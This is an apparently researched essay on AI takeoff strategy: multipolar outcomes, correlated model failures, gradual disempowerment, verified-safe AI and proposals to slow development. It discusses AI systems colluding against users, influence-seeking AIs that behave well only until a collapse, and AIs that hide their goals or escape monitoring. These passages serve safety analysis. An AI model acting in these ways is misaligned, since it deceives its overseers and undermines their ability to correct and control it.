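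- Surveillance then sets an upper limit on what any untrusted party could physically do.
- Security services use enough force or restriction to block whatever threats remain.

In the ten-system example, Drexler wants to push *c* close to 1 before the first serious failure. The defenders prepare unopposed and can use far more resources than an attacker, so this is more plausible than stopping a superintelligence that has just appeared. But a security system able to restrain every dangerous actor on Earth would have much of a singleton's power, at least over security. The necessity claim would then apply to the security system itself, unless several institutions could check it. Drexler acknowledges that his proposal raises deep questions about law and political order that he does not settle.

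He thinks the alternative, in which one AI with the right values takes over the world, has worse problems. No definition of human values would win general acceptance, and nobody could build a system that people would trust to run everything. An attempt to take control would also give powerful states a reason to attack first.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler looked back after four years and thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. His model fits the many specialised products that companies build with AI, but it fits less well with how those products work underneath, since many of them run on the same few general AI models, and customers increasingly use these AI models as agents for open-ended work.

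One way to restore some of the diversity is to organise AI systems more like human teams. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that effective groups have specialised roles and structured disagreement, while today's reasoning models produce a single conversation. It recommends systems that pursue several lines of thought in parallel, with some participants assigned to criticise the others. But if all the participants are copies of one model, the critics may share the others' blind spots.

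### Failures that happen together

The 40 per cent figure assumes that each system fails independently. Copies of one model do not, and their shared failures can be hard to see. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that one malicious prompt or unfamiliar situation could make every copy fail at once. If copies that are supposed to check each other's work fail this way, they will all confidently reach the same wrong answer, and the people in charge will think several systems have confirmed it.

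In the extreme case, all ten AIs are identical and either all fail or all behave. The chance of any failure drops from 40 to 5 per cent, but a failure would leave no healthy system to contain it. A more realistic case lies between this and full independence. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes all ten fail together, and that otherwise they fail independently, with each system's total risk still at 5 per cent. The table shows the chance of an uncontained failure if containment works only on isolated failures.

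| How the ten systems fail | No containment | 90% containment | 99% containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | 34% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| All together or not at all | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Identical systems are much safer than independent ones if nobody can contain a failure, because they have one chance to go wrong instead of ten. If containment is very good, independent systems are ten times as safe as identical ones. The small shared flaw then accounts for most of the remaining risk, so improving containment further would hardly help.

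The sufficiency claim also partly holds again if the systems are identical, because a proof that covers their common model covers all ten copies and removes the whole 5 per cent. The proof would no longer cover every AI once an owner retrained a copy or someone built an eleventh AI to a different design.

Today's leading models are somewhere between independent and identical. Different companies train them, but often with similar methods and much of the same public text. A developer that distils another company's model may copy some of its flaws along with its abilities.

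AIs could also fail together on purpose, by colluding against the people who use them. Drexler argues that this is fairly easy to prevent among systems that answer questions. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can observe one another. It is much harder among many different systems that have no memory of earlier tasks, especially if any one of them could expose the others. He therefore suggests having several AIs propose answers and using others, with different training and opposing objectives, to check them for errors and deception.

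If one of ten systems proposes something harmful and each of the other nine independently has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.5^9, or about 0.2 per cent. If the nine are identical and all make the same choice, that chance is 50 per cent. Drexler's conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory that controls exactly what each system sees than among commercial agents that remember past work and constantly negotiate with other companies' agents.

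### Losing control without a winner

In the argument so far, something goes wrong only when an AI pursues goals its owner did not intend. Christiano expected powerful AI to spread widely before any one project dominated. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose control in such a world, first through systems that do more or less what their users ask.

Machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, so an AI told to improve the figures might learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. A company's AI might find that manipulating customers raises profits more than serving them. For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the systems become too complicated for people to follow, they need AI to judge the results, and that AI also has to work towards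 something measurable. A state that slows down to fix the problem falls behind its rivals. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" because there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

His other route ends in a sudden collapse. Training might produce some AIs that want influence for its own sake. They would behave well, because systems that seem useful and trustworthy get more responsibility, and so they would be hard to tell apart from trustworthy ones. Good behaviour would stop helping them gain influence once society depended so heavily on AI that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off the collapse. A few systems would malfunction, the disruption would put others in conditions they were never trained for, and those that want influence would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

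On this account, the numbers in the ten-system example change over time. The chance of containing a failure falls as people hand over more of their institutions to AI, and failures that are independent in normal times become correlated in a crisis. Christiano also notes that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare for a large one.

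Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks it can be a mistake to look for the system that fails. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he compares the problem to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and the straggler soon catches up. The group reaches the restaurant no matter who is in front. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out each step.

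His main example is the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and within a few years most of them have replaced their human workers. Their AIs roughly aim to maximise production. People enjoy cheap goods at first and find it hard to show that anyone has harmed them. By the time people realise the companies are not preserving what humans need, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production eventually uses up farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

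Critch retells the story twice, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with governments demanding detailed reports from the companies. In the second version, countries with looser rules attract business and the strict ones give in. The ending is the same each time because the companies are all still under pressure to produce more. Replacing one faulty AI does not help much if its replacement faces the same pressure.

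One objection is that an AI company loyal to its human shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as any other. Its shareholders would own a growing share of the world, and because they need oxygen, they would have reason to protect it. The story works only if loyalty makes a company less competitive, or if each company keeps its own profits while everyone shares the damage. Ordinary companies already spread damage this way when they pollute. But governments have reduced many kinds of pollution by imposing the same rules on all competitors, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they could still do that when companies are fully automated.

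In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why governments might lose both the ability and the motive. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. States also depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Some states that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, so they can listen to their citizens less. If AI did most of the work, every state could end up in a similar position.

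Nobody has to plan this. Companies replace people because their competitors do, states automate their armies because other states do, and young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the resulting loss of power. In the milder case, people might stay rich but lose their influence over the economy and the government. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford to live.

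The usual remedies may also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people gain financial security but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. If the government restricts AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains more control over what they think. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough.

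This is a more serious challenge to the sufficiency claim than the arithmetic of ten systems, because people could lose control even if all ten were proved safe. Whether they would depends on what was proved. If the AIs were proved to obey their owners, they could still carry out every step that Kulveit and colleagues describe. AIs proved to care about humanity as a whole might warn people, refuse some orders or agree among themselves to compete less, but few companies would want to buy an AI that might refuse to help them beat a rival.

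Research that classifies AI risks also treats this risk as a problem involving many agents. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the remedy lies outside the AI systems, in how society adopts them and whether people can still meet their basic needs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects some of the hardest challenges to arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with them.

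In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. He expects people who see their jobs and influence disappearing to form movements and demand new laws, and he expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. He also predicts a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives.

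Billions of people seem unlikely to lose their livelihoods without organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI companies to spend their growing wealth on changing public opinion and government policy. Resistance should therefore work best early, while strikes still hurt employers and soldiers can still refuse orders. It might also lead to violent conflict, which Jedlička thinks these scenarios underestimate. Christiano fears that shocks such as a conflict between states could set off a general collapse.

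### Fast with several winners, slow with one

A slow takeoff and a multipolar outcome can each happen without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. Critch separates the two distinctions and describes both fast and slow multipolar takeoffs. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the writers who looked for slow routes to dominance provide the examples with a single winner.

| | One winner | Several comparable powers |
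|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | The first superintelligence takes control before rivals can respond | Automated organisations take over the economy within about a year |
| Slow takeoff | One project or bloc gradually outgrows the rest | The Production Web, or gradual disempowerment |

In Critch's fast story, a company releases free software for building automated organisations that negotiate deals. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. In the second year, three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide the planet among themselves to avoid a war. Bostrom would class a takeoff of this length as moderate, but it leaves governments little time to respond, and no single system controls the whole planet.

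A fast takeoff could also produce several winners if the leading projects started it within days of each other, or if one developer sold its model to many buyers who kept control of their own copies. Hanson has described an economy of emulated human brains that might double in size every few weeks, with a vast number of minds competing in it. Conversely, Drexler accepts that research by many separate AI services could still produce one leader. A company could pull far ahead of everyone else if its private tools sped up its own research enough.

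Evidence that takeoff will be slow is therefore not enough to refute the necessity claim. The claim weakens if several powers exist and can contain one another's failures. A slow takeoff makes containment easier, because people need time to notice that an AI has gone wrong and to agree on what to do. In a takeoff of a few days, ten comparable AIs could all fail before any government had met to discuss the first failure. Christiano thinks that in a fast enough takeoff, the failures he describes would happen inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

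### The second transition

A multipolar world might also not last. Bostrom calls the arrival of machine superintelligence the first transition. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, even if many powers remain after it, a further technological leap could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage in a *second transition*. One comment on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* suggests that multipolar worlds may become singletons within decades or centuries, and that this helps to justify the book's focus on singletons.

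An AI could make the leap without having led for long. Takahashi assumes that rivals usually catch up after a while, but points out that one AI could gain extra resources by luck and briefly hold a nearly decisive advantage. If it used that time to improve its technology or acquire more resources until the advantage was decisive, its temporary lead would become permanent.

AI may also lack some of the limits that stop human organisations from growing indefinitely. A large company has trouble keeping its staff loyal and passing information between departments. Wu accepts Bostrom's point that the parts of an AI could all share one goal, so it might expand without losing nearly as much to selfishness and leaks. Wu doubts that this makes a singleton inevitable, because growth can still run into diminishing returns that let competitors catch up.

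Even a small yearly risk of a multipolar world turning into a singleton adds up. At 2 per cent a year, the chance would reach half after about 34 years and 87 per cent after a century. The singleton's goals would still decide the future, so the second transition postpones the need for correct goals, perhaps by decades.

A delay of that length could be very valuable because it would give people years of experience with advanced AI, including failures they had survived, and better tools for checking its goals. They could also use the time to form a singleton by treaty. Its members could keep the right to change its rules, so getting the starting point exactly right would matter less.

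Others expect the delay to do more harm than good. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* doubts that a multipolar outcome would do much to prevent a later singleton, if singletons are possible at all, and argues that it would make alignment much harder. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives one reason, because teams in the model take more risks when more of them compete. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) accepts that many AIs might settle into a fairly stable balance, but leaves open how far human values would survive in it.

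If the balance does break, proving one system safe will again do little to reduce the risk. Suppose that all ten systems are still running, one of them is proved safe, and each is equally likely to win the second transition. The proof then lowers the chance that a faulty AI ends up in control from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. To remove the risk, people would need a guarantee for every system that could win, or a way to prevent any of them from winning.

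## Proving safety one domain at a time, and the takeoff speed this assumes

Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose AI has good goals, but engineers have proved that some software cannot fail in certain ways. Some researchers want to extend such proofs to AI one use at a time, beginning with narrow, well-understood jobs. A *staged guarantee* covers only what an AI does in one job, so it doesn't require knowing the AI's ultimate goals.

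*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method and argues that testing alone cannot justify much confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Bridge builders once had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade only after engineers had a better theory of why bridges stand up.

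### World model, specification and verifier

The method has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions would affect the outside world.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* is a program that works out whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces evidence that others can check.

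The strongest evidence is a proof that the AI will never break the specification. A more realistic result is an upper limit on risk, such as "if this model is accurate, the chance of a blackout in the next 24 hours is at most one in 100,000". The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the effects of its outputs.

Specifications are easiest to write for narrow jobs. Nobody has a precise definition of "harmful advice", and a capable AI might exploit any gap between a rough definition and what people meant. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. One example is "keep the temperature below 80 degrees", unlike the open-ended "make people as happy as possible".

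The world model also has to cover people, who are hard to predict. Engineers can handle this by listing a wide range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe whichever of them happens. The guarantee then doesn't depend on predicting what anyone will do, but the AI has to be more cautious.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could not carry out an elaborate takeover plan without accurate predictions of its own, so if AI is that dangerous, good enough models must be possible. That doesn't show that models can be good enough for verification. A verifier has to cover every route to disaster, using a model that people can audit, whereas an AI planning a takeover has to predict only the results of its own plan and can adjust as it goes.

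### A guarantee for a power grid

Suppose an AI balances a power grid by deciding when batteries charge and which power stations raise their output. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, or the frequency of the current drifts and equipment starts to disconnect. For Britain, the specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 cycles a second and every power line to stay within its safe load. The world model would describe the power stations, the lines, errors in the weather forecast and the range of possible demand.

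Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, doubts that anyone can write out a direct proof for a neural network that controls a grid. The alternative is to train an AI to find a *certificate*, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the grid is safe. One type is a function *V* that gives every possible state of the grid a number, zero or higher, and meets two conditions:

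- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the average value of *V* one step later is no higher than its value now.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no greater than the present value of *V*. If the grid had a 1 per cent chance of reaching a state where *V* is at least 1, the average future value of *V* would be at least 0.01, so *V* could not be lower than that today. If *V* is 0.0001 today, the risk is at most one in 10,000. A suitable *V* may be very hard to find, but a small program that people trust can check it much more easily, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

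The operators would still prepare for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller that takes over if the two diverge. Switching the AI off without a backup would be dangerous, since something has to keep balancing the grid.

They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time, because small chances of error add up over time, as they do over an AI's many rewrites of itself. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each five-minute step, the guarantee has a 99.97 per cent chance of holding for a day but only a 90 per cent chance of holding for a year. Renewing the approval every day helps only if the operators use each day's data to correct the model.

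### Proofs that reach down to the hardware

*Provably safe systems* (2023), which Tegmark wrote with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, makes the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path that guarantees control of advanced AI. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Tegmark therefore wants machines and infrastructure to have built-in limits on what AI can do.

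Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through weaknesses in the physical hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more demanding approach that also covers the hardware. It starts with sensors, memory and processors that reveal any tampering and come with proofs based on physics. Engineers then combine these parts into larger systems and build the proofs for those systems from the proofs for the parts. Possible products include AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set date, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

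Such machines would also limit unverified AI, because a hostile AI could not use them to make a pathogen. But an attacker might need only one old synthesiser, so people would have to replace or guard all the existing ones. That could take years even if AI wrote every proof in an afternoon.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has been testing the staged approach since mid-2024 in its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple led the programme first, and Nora Ammann directs it now. ARIA originally hoped that successful demonstrations would prove the method worked and help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind verifiers, which it called gatekeepers.

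AI then improved faster than ARIA had expected. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop the machine learning the programme needed, because it now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

Ammann's plan also drops the hope of agreement on gatekeepers, because timely international consensus has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A good precedent is seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken too much skilled labour to use on large systems, but AI might greatly reduce the labour needed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million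 for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including the code on millions of Android devices.

Energy systems remain a possible later application, but the programme is due to end in December 2027. The new aim is more modest and depends less on other people's cooperation, because verified software protects its users against unverified AI even if nobody else adopts the method. But it does nothing to stop an AI that persuades an employee to hand over a password or outcompetes its rivals.

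### If takeoff lasts months

ARIA's programme will have taken about three and a half years. If AI made such work ten times as fast, a similar programme would take about four months, and many teams could work on different domains at once. New proofs could therefore still be possible during a takeoff of months. People would still have to decide what the specifications should require and check the assumptions behind them, and they could not do that ten times as fast without relying heavily on AI.

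Operating experience is even harder to speed up. A controller must run for about thirty years without a failure to show, from operation alone and with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once in ten years. Running it on thirty similar grids could provide that evidence in one year, but getting it in six months would require sixty. A proof reduces the need for such evidence, though only experience can show whether the world model is right.

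A fast takeoff would also make the models outdated. New AI-run factories could change the demand for electricity within weeks, and attackers could find methods the models left out. If ε in the grid example rose from one in a million to one in 10,000, the probability that the guarantee holds for a day would fall to about 97 per cent.

The strategy also depends on other developers adopting the method before unverified AI becomes dominant. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once people have good specifications and tools, verifying each additional AI will take little extra work. But those tools have to exist before developers choose how to deploy their systems. In a takeoff of months, general-purpose agents could spread through most of the economy while only a few domains had usable models, and proving one system safe among many unproven ones would remove little of the total risk.

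Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people implement them globally. Someone therefore still has to restrain unverified AI. Verification could make this easier, for example by letting rival governments confirm, without trusting each other, that data centres obey limits on computing power. The governments would first have to agree on the limits and be willing to enforce them.

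### A wait before using each new model

Companies and governments could also try to slow takeoff. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had just paused its training after a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face.

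In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent AIs from building their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He opposes a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would deny people great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

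The growth equation gives a rough idea of what a wait would do. If AI does all the research and recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt = I/R. If developers can use only AI that is at least W days old, this becomes

dI/dt = I(t − W)/R

Growth is still exponential in the long run, but the doubling time rises from T to T′, where T′ = T × 2^(W/T′).

| Doubling time with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
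|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 375 days | 405 days | 423 days |
| 91 days | 100 days | 126 days | 141 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days | 37 days |

A delay before each new AI is used for research would hardly change a slow takeoff but would greatly lengthen a very fast one. It would even stop the growth curve from reaching infinity in a finite time, because research would always depend on an earlier, less capable AI.

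Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a more detailed model to estimate the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait, assuming the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The assumption about small improvements is also generous, because under Amodei's wording a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant.

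Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own models. Lifland estimates that using it throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

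The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, so a delay of three and a half to five months could use up most or all of a lead that size. The loss would be smaller if followers depend on copying the leader, because they would then slow down too. Even then, the United States would not have the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary, so he thinks an international agreement is probably essential.

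### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In the best case, researchers would replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI that they could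 prove safe.

AI companies would also publish nearly all their research, so dozens of them could catch up with the leaders. This is meant to prevent a single company or country from gaining control, but the review *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the chance of a multipolar world at only about 70 per cent.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argued that a few months would probably not be enough. A misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on finding each problem and fixing it quickly. They might have to start over with a different design several times. He thought even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

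The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. Together, these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

The deal might also collapse. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated a 50 per cent chance that it would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040. A constant annual risk from 2029 would be about 6 per cent, which would give the deal a 73 per cent chance of lasting at least five years.

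If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than before it, because countries would have kept building chips. Kokotajlo thinks they might restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, which would make takeoff faster. Plan A therefore requires countries to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal, returning everyone to roughly where they started. Each government would have to believe that the others would go through with this.

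Another danger is that a secret project could match top human experts without being detected. The team member put the chance of this happening before 2040 at about 10 per cent, partly because such a project would have only about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. One critic thought the legal AIs were the bigger problem, arguing that millions of genius-level systems would escape control or produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. The team relies on inspections and close monitoring to prevent this, but no one has tested those safeguards on systems this capable.

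Other critics doubt that China would accept a deal that kept it behind the United States, or that American politicians would accept one that let China catch up. The plan is meant to offer both sides enough wealth and safety to make agreement worthwhile. A crisis might make a deal easier to reach, but in a fast takeoff the crisis could come too late.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the inspection technology would take one or two years to prepare. Plan A sets the deal in 2029, but by November 2026 its authors expected AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. Lifland now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China during the pause. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the US restart development as slowly as it can without losing to China.
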